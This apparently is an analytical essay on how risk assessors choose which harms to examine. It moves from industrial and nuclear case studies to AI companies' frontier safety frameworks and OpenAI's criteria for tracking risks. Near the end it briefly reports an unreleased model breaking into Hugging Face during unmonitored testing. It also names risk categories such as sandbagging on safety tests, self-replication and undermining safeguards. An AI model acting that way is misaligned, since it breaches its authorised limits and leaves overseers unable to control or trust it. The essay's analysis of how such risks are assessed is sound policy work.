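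The organisers then fixed the pipe lengths, the number of deliveries and the hours of use, and asked for new estimates. For the ten-inch pipe, the highest estimate was now only about six times the lowest. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the range had shrunk to one or two orders of magnitude for everything except the unloading of trucks, but their own figures are more mixed. For the arm that unloads ships, the highest estimate was still about 600 times the lowest. For the rupture of a truck's tank, the ratio rose from about 150 to about 3,100.

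Agreement of this kind can also come from leaving out causes. One team originally estimated once in about 4,800 years for the feed pipeline, the highest frequency any team gave, mainly because of external impacts on the pipe. It had already assumed the 10 metres of pipe and 8,000 hours of use a year that the organisers later set for everyone, so those values can't explain why its new estimate was 46 times lower. Most likely, the team had dropped external impacts or greatly reduced their contribution. If so, the teams' estimates moved closer together partly because the team that had considered the widest range of causes narrowed it.

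The truck accident shows the same problem more clearly. The arm connecting a truck to the plant can break or come loose, and most teams thought this would happen less than once in 100,000 years. One team estimated about once in 500 years. It had divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Databases had a failure rate only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses accounted for most of its estimate.

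Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic and note that the range would be much narrower without it. They may be right, since the other teams' general failure rates could already include some of those causes. But a truck could plausibly spill ammonia by driving off while still connected, and a reader who discards the outlier may be discarding the only estimate that includes this cause. AI assessors face the same choice when they have a benchmark for one route to harm and only a guess for three others. Reporting only the benchmark result amounts to guessing that the other three routes contribute nothing, even though it looks more rigorous.

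The teams agreed much more closely on how to rank the accidents by likelihood. All six that calculated probabilities placed the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents, and four of them placed the ship-unloading accident among the most likely. The seventh team came close to reversing this order. It counted how many independent failures would have to coincide for each accident, instead of calculating probabilities. The tank rupture needed only one or two, so the team considered it likely, while the ship accident needed more than three. Lauridsen and colleagues object that this method counts the barriers but ignores how strong each one is. The six teams thus agreed partly because they had the same idea of what a risk estimate is.

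The teams also interpreted the same scenario differently. Their common list included "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, which some took to mean that the whole contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the steel tank broke but its concrete wall held the liquid, and one team assumed a hole in 40% of the roof. Under one set of weather conditions, the teams' estimates of the distance at which the gas could kill 1% of people ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres. Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty in the final risk. An outside reader checking the teams' lists for "tank rupture" would have found it on every one, despite these differences.

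Omissions can also distort an assessment less than errors in measuring the listed risks. In the invented example of harms A, B and C, leaving out C made the reported risk a little under half the actual risk. In ASSURANCE, competent teams disagreed by a factor of thousands about accidents they had all listed. A planner keeping houses away from the pressurised tanks could have drawn the zone for lethal effects at 570 metres or at 3,800, depending on the team. For an established technology with well-known hazards, measuring the listed risks better may well be more urgent than looking for new ones.

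### What agreement between teams is worth

Seven teams can agree and still all miss an important hazard, and the chance of this depends on why teams miss things. Suppose each team has a 30% chance of overlooking a particular hazard. If their oversights are independent, the chance that all seven overlook it is 0.3⁷, or about 1 in 4,600. But if the project's instructions exclude the hazard, all seven will leave it out, and seven reports are no better than one. Methods that use the overlap between two teams' lists to estimate what both missed also fail to account for hazards that the instructions exclude.

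The ASSURANCE teams fall somewhere between these extremes. They used different methods, but they had the same documents, heard the same answers from the same staff and belonged to the same profession. Their subject was also unusually easy in one respect, because the plant handled one dangerous substance and the plans showed where it was. Assessors of a language model can't locate the source of a harm such as emotional dependence in this way.

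The exercise is therefore only a weak test of the argument about assessors' training. The organisers varied the teams' countries and methods, but all seven teams analysed industrial accidents for a living, whereas a team of ecologists might have listed the river first.

Using several teams can still show an assessor how uncertain the results are, which a single team cannot do. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an early European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team gave an error range for its own estimate. Those ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. A team can only account for the uncertainty it has thought of, and comparing its estimate with those of other teams reveals some of what it missed.

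### Why organisers end up fixing the list

Before ASSURANCE, eleven teams from several European countries took part in a similar exercise on major industrial hazards between 1988 and 1990. Markert and colleagues report that the final results differed very widely, but that the organisers could not analyse why in enough detail. ASSURANCE therefore worked in stages, and the teams held a workshop after each stage and started the next from a common basis.

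A later exercise on hydrogen had the same difficulty. In *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, Ham, Marangon and colleagues describe how nine organisations from seven countries assessed an imaginary filling station for hydrogen cars, surrounded by flats, a school and shops. At first, each organisation could choose which accidents to assess, which methods to use and how to present the risk.

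Two of the teams used a risk matrix, a grid that combines the likelihood of an accident with its severity and colours the result from green to red. The University of Pisa placed more than 20 scenarios in the red area, even after allowing for alarms and automatic shut-off. GexCon, a Norwegian company, placed all of its scenarios in the green area, where no further safety measures are necessary. This was partly because they divided the grid's axes differently, so the same accident could be red on one grid and green on the other. The organisations also disagreed about basic facts. Some assumed that escaping hydrogen would always catch fire, while another put the chance that it would not at up to 85%.

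Ham and colleagues concluded that they could hardly compare such varied results, so for a second stage they specified four leaks exactly, including the hole size and jet direction, and six organisations calculated the consequences. Even then, estimates of the peak explosion pressure inside the compressor building ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar. The lowest estimate came from assuming that the walls would give way early and release the pressure, and the highest from assuming that they were strong.

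Participants learned a lot about explosions in the second stage, but they could not learn anything about missing hazards, because everyone now had the same four hazards. ASSURANCE had the same limitation once all its teams were given one set of accidents to calculate. The organisers had good reasons for this, since nobody can compare estimates of different things. But for a study of scoping, the most informative stage is the first, when the teams are still free to disagree about what to examine.

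Ham and colleagues attribute the differences in approach partly to the analysts' backgrounds and to the regulations in their countries. That is plausible, but the nine organisations differed in background, regulator and software all at once, so we can't tell which of these mattered. Separating these influences takes studies that compare assessors directly.

### Several testers and one AI model

The question of who chooses the list also arises in parallel tests of AI models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own internal safety tests on each other's publicly available models. Anthropic concentrated on flattery of users, self-preservation, whistleblowing and help with misuse. OpenAI concentrated on conflicting instructions, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, invented facts and scheming. The differences are informative because each company chose its own tests, and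 each list contained subjects that the other had not emphasised. Agreeing on a common set of tests first would have made the scores easier to compare, but it would have removed these differences.

Two companies in the same business can share a blind spot, as can seven teams of industrial risk analysts. An exercise to find missing categories would include testers who do not build models, perhaps clinical psychologists or a consumer organisation. The organisers would publish each group's first list of harms along with the results.

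Limited access would constrain even this exercise. The ASSURANCE teams could ask the plant's staff about anything the documents left unclear, and they still had to invent common assumptions for what the staff couldn't answer. A tester who can only query a model can't see who uses it, how often they come back or what they complain about. Psychologists with that kind of access might put emotional dependence at the top of their list and still have no way to study it.

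## Harms that past official assessments left out

Nobody had to act on the results of the ammonia and hydrogen exercises, so a missed hazard did no damage. Governments do act on their assessments when they build weapons, license reactors and plan for epidemics. In one case that historians have studied in unusual detail, American planners calculated the blast damage from nuclear weapons for about half a century but left out the fire damage.

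### What blast and fire do to a city

A nuclear explosion sends out a blast wave, a sudden rise in air pressure followed by violent winds, which crushes buildings or knocks them over. The explosion's heat ignites paper, wood and furniture over a wide area, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas pipes and stoves. When many fires start at once, they can merge into a mass fire, or firestorm, which draws in hurricane-strength winds.

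Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, presents Lynn Eden's estimate of the fire damage from a 300-kiloton weapon, twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. Within tens of minutes, a mass fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles, considerably more than the blast would wreck. Eden considers it very conservative to say that fire doubles the damage from a modern weapon.

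Leaving fire out of damage estimates would affect how many weapons a government buys. Suppose a planner must destroy 120 square miles of targets, and each weapon destroys 20 square miles by blast but 40 by fire. A planner who counts only blast will ask for six weapons when three would do. *City on Fire* (Eden, 2004) argues that counting only blast let American planners demand a far larger arsenal than they needed. They would also have underestimated how many civilians an attack would kill.

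### How blast became the measure of damage

Eden's explanation begins with conventional bombing in the Second World War. British bombers burned whole cities, while American air doctrine favoured precision bombing, hitting particular factories or railway yards with high explosive. An officer who wants to knock down a factory needs to know how strong it is. According to CISAC's *Whole World on Fire*, a summary of Eden's book from the Stanford centre where she worked, this doctrine led the Air Force to learn to predict nuclear blast very well but did not advance its knowledge of nuclear fire.

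The Air Force's choice of experts followed the same pattern. Brode (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, recalls that civil engineers who knew how structures respond to force played important roles in developing the targeting method, and that no comparable fire experts took part. Harold Brode, a physicist, spent the first decades of his career on blast. By the early 1950s, Air Force analysts could use a system of "vulnerability numbers" to predict blast damage to different kinds of target with considerable accuracy.

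The tests that followed produced more knowledge of blast but very little of fire. In March 1953, testers in Nevada made a wooden house highly fire-resistant before exposing it to a nuclear explosion, so that they could measure the blast damage without a fire interfering. John G. Lewis, who planned nuclear tests for the Defense Department until 1974, describes the wider practice in a letter in Physics Today's *Book Review on Fire*. Experimenters studied how heat starts fires separately from their experiments on buildings. Most of their test structures were simplified models, and fire received less attention as the results replaced the evidence from Japan.

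Separating two effects is normally good experimental practice. Here, it meant the engineers kept getting better data on one effect and could truthfully say they lacked data on the other.

### Warnings that the planners received

The planners must have known about fire, because several people in government raised it. In 1952, analysts at RAND, the Air Force's research arm, wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city should produce a firestorm reaching four miles from the centre. Burr also reproduces a 1957 letter about a Pentagon study that criticised planners for overlooking "bonus" effects and concluded that smaller weapons could do the same job. According to the letter, the Pentagon suppressed the study and destroyed every copy.

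The most senior objections came in late 1960, when a new joint staff produced the first unified American plan for nuclear war. Within two weeks, Defence Secretary Thomas Gates, the head of the Navy, Arleigh Burke, and President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, had all criticised its reliance on blast. Burke thought it "certain that there will be many firestorms". But Eisenhower was about to leave office, and none of the three officials had time to change the plan.

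The joint staff explained why the damage estimates left out fire in a secret report in June 1961. Its analysts looked at Hiroshima and Nagasaki and concluded that firestorms "may or may not occur". From then on, at the latest, planners were excluding fire for a stated reason rather than overlooking it. But almost nobody outside the planning staff could read that reason, so officials who relied on the estimates could easily mistake them for complete ones.

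Like the planners, analysts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, thought fire was unpredictable. In *The Effects of Nuclear War*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, they wrote that researchers had studied mass fire intensively but still had "no basis for estimating its probability".

### The attempt to add fire

Brode began working on the problem in the late 1970s. In 1983, he and a colleague, Richard Small, argued that a nuclear explosion would start so many fires at once that a large fire was bound to develop, whatever the details of the weather. They thought fire damage could be predicted as reliably as blast damage. The Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied the effects of nuclear weapons, paid for this research. Over the 1980s, Brode's team developed a method that planners could have combined with the existing vulnerability numbers.

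By the early 1990s, the planners had nearly adopted it. Then Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, deputy director of the joint staff, cancelled further research. Colley believed that nobody could predict fire and that the planners did not need to. He told Eden that "fire is gravy" because it only makes an attack worse.

Colley's reasoning is sound for a commander who must be sure of destroying a target. Such a commander can ignore any effect that might not happen, because unexpected damage is a bonus. The same calculation gives the wrong answer for someone who wants to know how many civilians will die, or how few weapons would be enough. The planners had produced a minimum estimate of damage, and other people used it as a best estimate.

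Interest in fire continued after the cancellation. Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence* lists a guide to nuclear fire that Brode wrote for a Pentagon agency in 2000 and a talk he gave at a workshop in 2004. In CISAC's *Underestimating nuclear weapons' effects can cause tragic repetition of past errors*, a later summary of her argument, Eden concedes that physicists may have become somewhat more willing to accept the findings, but argues that this will change little until planners include fire in their algorithms.

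### Zimmerman's objections

The physicist Peter Zimmerman thought that ordinary technical reasons explained most of this history. In a review of Eden's book, Zimmerman (2005), in *Whole World on Fire*, made three main points:

- Planners explode most weapons high in the air, where blast does the most damage. Eden's example was unfair because it used a burst that favoured fire.
- Nobody had reliable calculations of mass fire until the 1980s, so earlier planners had nothing to put in their plans.
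- The planners were badly paid people working in secret and under pressure, in an agency with the usual inertia. Zimmerman accused Eden of seeing a conspiracy instead.

Eden (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, replied that she had argued against any such conspiracy, and that Zimmerman had wrongly described her example as a 100-kiloton bomb exploding on the ground, when it was a 300-kiloton bomb exploding at 1,500 feet. Zimmerman (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, apologised for the error but thought the correct figures helped his case. To get comparable blast effects from two weapons, planners scale the height of the explosion by the cube root of the ratio of their yields. A 300-kiloton weapon has 20 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, which exploded at about 1,800 feet. The cube root of 20 is about 2.7, so the equivalent height is about 5,000 feet, not 1,500.

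Brode defended the lower height because it would put enormous pressure on the Pentagon, which has important offices underground. Even if Zimmerman was right about the height, he did not recalculate the two areas, so his objection does not show how much smaller the difference would be. His own rule of thumb also supports Eden on the main point. He wrote that blast is the chief effect of weapons up to perhaps 100 kilotons and that larger ones are mainly useful for starting fires. Burr gives yields of 300 and 335 kilotons for two of the main American missile warheads, both above Zimmerman's threshold.

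The two sides disagree even about Hiroshima. Zimmerman wrote that blast destroyed a far greater area than fire did. *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2015) reproduces a map on which the burned area extends well beyond the area that blast demolished. Some of this disagreement may come from what each side counts as blast damage, since a blast wave breaks windows much further away than it flattens houses.

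### What survives of Eden's account

Frankel and colleagues provide a useful check because they criticise official knowledge of nuclear effects without adopting Eden's explanation. They confirm that planners never included fire in their calculations of expected damage, and say fire received less attention because it was hard to quantify. They also report that the efforts to build a reliable tool for predicting fire "were all judged failures", but they still think a rough estimate of fire damage is possible for a broad assessment of what a nuclear war would do.

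Self-interest does not easily explain why fire was left out. Planners had a reason to count it, because each weapon would then appear more effective, but officers who wanted a larger arsenal had a reason to exclude it. Neither incentive explains the outcome without evidence about who held which view. Brode and Lewis, who both worked inside the system, say there was no conspiracy, and Zimmerman later conceded that perhaps he should not have accused Eden of alleging one.

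The effect of the experts' training is harder to separate from the difficulty of the problem. Blast damage was easier to predict than fire damage because it depends less on a building's contents and use. That alone might have led the engineers to focus on blast. But Brode agrees with Eden that early planning might have been different if researchers had put the same effort into fire, and Lewis's account of the tests shows how little effort they put into it. So the inability to predict fire damage came partly from the nature of fire and partly from earlier choices about what to measure.

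The decision of the early 1990s should be the best test of whether difficulty or habit was the main obstacle, because a workable method should have removed the difficulty. Eden thinks Brode had such a method and the planners still refused it, which suggests that their habits mattered more. If the method did not work, as the official judgement reported by Frankel and colleagues implies, Colley had a good technical reason to stop. The records of the decision were still classified when Burr wrote. Zimmerman, though, came close to Eden's thesis at the end of his reply, where he said that on her evidence the agencies had not changed for five decades, "even when new and good information was provided".

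The well-supported part of Eden's account is that the planners knew about fire, excluded it, and then collected the kind of evidence that made the exclusion look reasonable. Whether they could have predicted fire as well as they predicted blast is still disputed.

### Fire in the Reactor Safety Study

Fire was also the weak point in the Reactor Safety Study, an assessment conducted in public that the US Atomic Energy Commission started in 1972. It was the first full attempt to calculate the chance of a serious accident at a nuclear power station. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, describes a team of more than 50 staff and contractors under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They drew up chains of failures, estimated the chance of each, and combined the results. General Electric had tried something similar in the 1950s and given up, partly because its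 staff had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail.

Rasmussen's team published a draft in 1974. On 22 March 1975, a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, in a cable room beneath the control room that two reactors shared. The fire disabled all the emergency cooling systems of one reactor and most of those of the other (Lochbaum, 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). Engineers had given each reactor several safety systems so that if one failed, the others would still work, but the cables for a system and its backups could burn in the same fire.

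The final version of the study came out that October. By then, the team had considered the Browns Ferry fire and estimated how likely it had been to melt the reactor core. They concluded that fires added a negligible amount to the overall risk. Since they excluded fires on the basis of an estimate, whether the exclusion was justified depends on how good that estimate was.

Critics doubted the study, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) were "unconvinced" that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little risk as the study claimed. Because no such analysis can be complete, they wanted the study to show, with reasonable assurance, that any risks it left out were small.

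Later studies of individual plants support the doubts about fire. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, found that about a third of plants reported a greater risk of core damage from fire than from "internal events", such as a burst pipe or a failed pump. At those plants, an analysis limited to internal events would miss more than half of the combined risk from fire and internal events. EPRI warns that the studies used different assumptions, so the one-third figure is approximate.

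Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's total was too high or too low, because its team had also made some pessimistic assumptions. For example, the team did not count operators' ability to improvise, which had helped at Browns Ferry. An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, argued that the figures were probably too pessimistic and could not be too optimistic by more than a factor of four. An overestimate of one risk can hide the omission of another, leaving the total about right but the priorities wrong. A plant could then spend its money on pumps when it should be moving cables.

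This gap drew serious scrutiny within three years of the final study, while the dispute about nuclear war plans lasted for decades. The reactor study was public, a real fire had tested one of its conclusions, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed reviewers with a wide range of views. The commission then withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate.

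### Preparing for influenza

The British government's National Risk Register of 2017 had separate entries for pandemic influenza, which officials thought could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, and emerging infectious diseases, which they thought could kill up to 100. The lower figure suits a disease like SARS, which hospitals and health officials contained in 2003, but not a new virus that spreads as easily as influenza. Covid-19, which is caused by such a virus, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

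The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, in 2024. Hallett concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. The strategy assumed that the virus would spread whatever anyone did, so it focused mainly on coping with the sick and the dead, and far less on stopping transmission. Officials had no worked-out plan for a national lockdown.

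The official list therefore included the harm, but the scenario left out the dangerous version and was too mild to prompt much preparation. The idea was not new to officials. In 2016, they had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in an exercise called Alice, and participants had raised the question of quarantine. Little came of this before a real pandemic exposed the gap in preparation.

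Hallett blamed groupthink among advisers. She also found that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough. She recommended, among other things, "red teams" of outsiders to question the government's assumptions about emergencies.

It was a mistake to plan for influenza, the most likely pandemic, as if it represented all the others. Influenza was still a sensible first priority, because it had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Some of the work also proved useful, since officials drew on a draft influenza bill when they wrote the emergency law for Covid-19.

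### A weedkiller and its instructions

In the British dispute over 2,4,5-T, the assessors listed the right harm but made a doubtful assumption about how people would be exposed to it. Farmers and foresters used this weedkiller to clear brush. It contained traces of highly toxic dioxin from its manufacture, and the farmworkers' union campaigned for a ban. The government's Advisory Committee on Pesticides, a panel of scientific experts, reviewed the evidence several times. In 1980, it again concluded that the product was safe if people used it in the recommended way and for the recommended purposes.

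*Citizen Science* (1995), by the sociologist Alan Irwin, shows how much of the dispute depended on that "if". Farmworkers said they often could not follow the recommendations, because protective clothing might be missing or unbearable in hot weather, and a worker who refused to spray could get into trouble with the employer. The union surveyed its members and compiled a dossier of cases in which illness, miscarriage or birth defects had followed exposure.

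The committee did not accept that these cases showed the weedkiller was to blame. It may have been right, because miscarriages are common and a collection of cases has no comparison group. But the union's point about working conditions did not depend on proving that anyone had fallen ill. Suppose that a worker who follows the instructions absorbs a tenth of the safe limit, and that one without gloves absorbs twenty times as much. The second worker then absorbs double the limit, and a calculation that assumes workers follow the instructions is correct only for the first.

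The committee included the toxicologists it needed to interpret animal experiments, but not the people who knew how spraying worked in practice. Its members treated those people's evidence mainly as weak epidemiology.

### Why these cases cannot show how common gaps are

People remember these assessments because something went wrong or because someone disputed them. An agency might set aside 100 possible harms, be right about 97 of them, and become known for the other three. Hindsight also makes the rehearsal of a coronavirus outbreak look like an obvious warning, but officials rehearsed other emergencies that have not happened.

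The four cases are also unrepresentative because in each of them somebody had raised the missing harm before the assessors' conclusions came into serious doubt. A historian or an inquiry could find the evidence in letters, minutes or a union dossier. A true omission, where nobody raised the harm, leaves no such evidence. The historical record therefore overrepresents exclusions relative to omissions, and these four cases don't show that somebody always gives warning.

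To find out how often assessments leave out harms, researchers would have to choose a set of assessments without knowing how they turned out and then follow all of them.

### Audits of environmental forecasts

Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to publish an environmental impact statement before they undertake a major project, and many other countries have similar rules. Each statement contains predictions about effects on water quality, traffic or jobs, for example, which an auditor can later compare with what happened.

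In *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), the political scientists Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher checked 239 forecasts from 29 American environmental impact statements. Fewer than a third of the outcomes closely matched the forecast, but few forecasts were clearly wrong, partly because so many were too vague for any outcome to contradict them.

Ralf Buckley's Australian audit, *How Accurate Are Environmental Impact Predictions?* (1991), covered only predictions precise enough to test. Their average accuracy was 44%, where 100% would be a perfect forecast. Accuracy was 33% when the damage turned out worse than predicted.

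Many predictions are never checked. In a 1984 audit of four British developments, Ron Bisset counted 791 predictions but could check only 77, usually because the others were too vague or nobody had collected the right data. Of those 77, 57 (74%) were probably accurate, but this is little evidence of how accurate the other 714 were.

These audits show that assessors often make errors about the harms they list. The audits cannot measure how often assessors omit harms, because an auditor who starts from the predictions will never find a harm that nobody predicted. To find those harms, the auditor would have to start at the finished dam or oil terminal, ask residents and ecologists what had changed, and then look for each change in the original statement. Even this method would miss any change that nobody had noticed.

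### How often warnings prove false

If most warnings about neglected harms were false, assessors would be right to ignore most of them. Critics of precautionary regulation have often said, with examples, that governments overreact to such warnings. For the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 alleged false alarms and checked them against the evidence.

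They accepted only four cases as overreactions: the swine flu scare of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists had not yet settled the question. In some, regulators had never acted on the warning, so they could not have overreacted.

Critics picked out the 88 cases for argument, so four in 88, or about 5%, is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate among all warnings. A warning that everyone forgot would not be among the cases. Hansen and Tickner also counted a false alarm only if regulators had acted on it, so they measured how often governments act without need. An assessor deciding what to examine needs to know how often warnings turn out to be empty, including those that regulators ignored. The review does show that many well-known examples of overreaction are poor ones.

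False alarms can do harm. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu appeared at an army base in New Jersey, the American government vaccinated about 45 million people. No pandemic followed, and some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. But the harm came from vaccinating people, not from investigating the strain. Some experts had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was evidence that the virus was spreading.

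## Which harms AI companies and governments put on their lists

Developers of advanced AI models also have to choose which warnings to investigate, and many publish their choices in a frontier safety framework. Governments make similar choices when they write AI laws and decide what their testing institutes will examine. The lists overlap heavily, and few include an explanation of what was left out.

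### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published its assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, in which it found almost no commitments to look for unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues marked each framework against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it covered the subject in exemplary detail. A firm promise earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers gave the first scores, two others checked them for consistency, and the team combined them into weighted averages.

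Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But that isn't the only reason, since a company that matched the best score on each criterion would get 54%.

Nine of the twelve companies track between two and four types of risk. The usual ones are cyberattack, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Most companies don't explain why they chose these and left out others. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi company G42 scored above 10% on giving reasons for exclusions. Most of the gaps in the other frameworks could therefore be either deliberate exclusions or oversights.

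All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on looking for unknown risks. Amazon and G42 suggested that their adversarial testing might reveal new risks, and Nvidia said it may test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process meant to discover a new category of harm. Monitoring after release could also reveal such a harm, but nine of the twelve scored 10% or less on that.

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI planned to study the listed categories of risk in depth and promised a "dedicated workstream" for finding new ones, which it called "unknown unknowns". When Stelling and colleagues scored the 2025 version, OpenAI did no better than the other companies on finding new categories.

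### How far to trust the scores

The scores depend on SaferAI's reference list, which has only four suggested types of risk: cyberattack, CBRN, harmful manipulation and AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four. A company could do the same without considering discrimination, mental health or jobs, so the study can't reveal harms that both SaferAI and the companies leave out.

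Stelling and colleagues also scored only what companies promise in their frameworks, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but the researchers gave no credit for research that a framework doesn't mention, because the company may have stopped doing it. xAI promised to share its test results but then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. The scores may therefore be too low for a careful company that publishes little and too high for one that breaks its promises. They also reflect only whether a company has documented a process, not how good the process is.

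The choice of evidence affects the rankings. AI Lab Watch, which also considers safety research and other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues gave them 20% and 21%. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third, as the researchers disclose. Neither issue changes the result on unknown risks much. Every company scored 10% or below, and a more generous grader might have raised a few scores by a step but would still have found no actual process to credit.

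The study is already out of date for at least two companies. It scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. OpenAI published a second framework on 28 May 2026 and said the first was still the foundation of its approach.

In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the first one as well. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had concluded that the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. One reason was that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability. The other was that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.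 Cyberattack had been on OpenAI's list of harms for years, so the gap was in which systems it monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify Astra as the company's first "critical" model.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually clear about how a risk gets onto the list. OpenAI tracks a capability (sets thresholds and tests for it) only if the resulting risk meets five conditions.

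| Test | What OpenAI requires | Harms it tends to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm | Harms whose mechanism nobody can yet describe, such as surprises when many AI agents interact |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Harms that develop outside a test, such as dependence on a chatbot |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Harms that stay small even when added up |
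| Net new | An outcome impossible with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost, or for that attacker | Old harms that AI makes somewhat more common, such as discrimination in hiring |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure could remedy | Slow harms that somebody could still put right, such as many job losses |

A risk has to pass all five tests, so even fairly lenient tests produce a short list. If each test let through 70% of the candidates, and the tests were independent, only about 17% would pass all five.

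Emotional dependence shows how the tests combine. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and one in 100,000 comes to grave harm through dependence on it. That makes 5,000 people, enough to count as severe. But the harm builds up over months, the company could reduce it by changing the product, and no evaluation before release would track it closely. It would therefore fail two of the tests, even if there were ten times as many victims.

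The result of the "net new" test depends heavily on how an assessor describes the outcome. Criminals could defraud people in 2021, so "fraud" fails. "One criminal holding convincing conversations with a million victims at once" might pass, because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if its scale or cost is new. Two assessors could therefore agree on every fact about AI and fraud but disagree about whether fraud belongs on the list.

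All five tests also start from something a model can do. Thresholds for dangerous capability won't detect harm that a model causes because it lacks an ability, such as when it confidently gives patients the wrong dose.

OpenAI places some of the risks that fail its criteria in "research categories", and promises to work on explaining the danger and finding ways to measure it. The five categories are acting alone over long periods, deliberately underperforming in safety tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. All of them concern weapons or loss of control, and none concerns users' health or slow changes in society. OpenAI says its other safety work addresses many lesser harms, so it may still be working on a harm that the framework omits. But the framework sets no threshold for such a harm, and so includes no test for it that could hold back a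 release.

Fortune (2025) reported that specialists were divided over the new criteria, with some praising OpenAI for its clearer risk categories and others worried by the changes. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong.

### Different reasons for leaving out the same harm

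OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, both decided not to track nuclear weapons, but for different reasons. OpenAI argued that building a bomb requires fissile material, special equipment and classified knowledge, and that nobody can study the problem fully without access to classified information. It also prioritized research on nuclear risks over radiological ones because it thought nuclear risks were probably much more severe.

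Cohere excluded nuclear and radiological risks, autonomy, and self-replication because it considered studies of how likely these capabilities are to arise and cause harm "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" (quoted in Stelling et al.).

OpenAI gives the better reason for treating a risk as low, because the shortage of fissile material makes a chatbot's advice less useful to a terrorist, whereas weak studies leave the size of a risk unknown. If every company waited for mature methods before testing, researchers would also have fewer results to help them develop those methods. Cohere's position is still defensible for a small developer, which can't build a new field of measurement alone, and a poor test might reassure people who ought to stay worried. Stelling and colleagues scored Cohere's reasons for exclusion at 10% at most, which seems harsh when most companies gave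 none.

Nuclear weapons returned to OpenAI's list in 2026, but only in the name of a category. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for European and Californian rules, has a CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) category with three tiers of danger. The two higher tiers mention only chemical and biological threats, and OpenAI prioritizes tests for the biological ones. Anyone who ticks "CBRN" on a reference list would count four kinds of weapon when only two have a threshold.

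Manipulation has had a similar history. OpenAI tracked persuasion until April 2025, when it dropped it from the framework. It argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, that its usage rules already prohibited political manipulation, and that persuasion did not meet the framework's five criteria. It didn't specify which ones persuasion failed. Google DeepMind, which had access to the same published research, includes harmful manipulation among the risks it tracks. Since two companies with similar products made opposite decisions, the evidence alone evidently did not determine either one.

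OpenAI added harmful manipulation to its 2026 framework because the European code requires signatories to assess it. The framework's other three categories each have three tiers, but manipulation has only a paragraph, in which OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is reasonable for political campaigns, which depend on thousands of accounts and posts that a test of the model alone can't reproduce. But because manipulation has no tiers, no level of it would rule out a model's release under the framework. OpenAI's examples are also all political, so it is unclear whether the category includes a chatbot that persuades one user to hand over their savings.

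On SaferAI's list of four risks, OpenAI's coverage would now be 100%, although it has added no threshold for manipulation.

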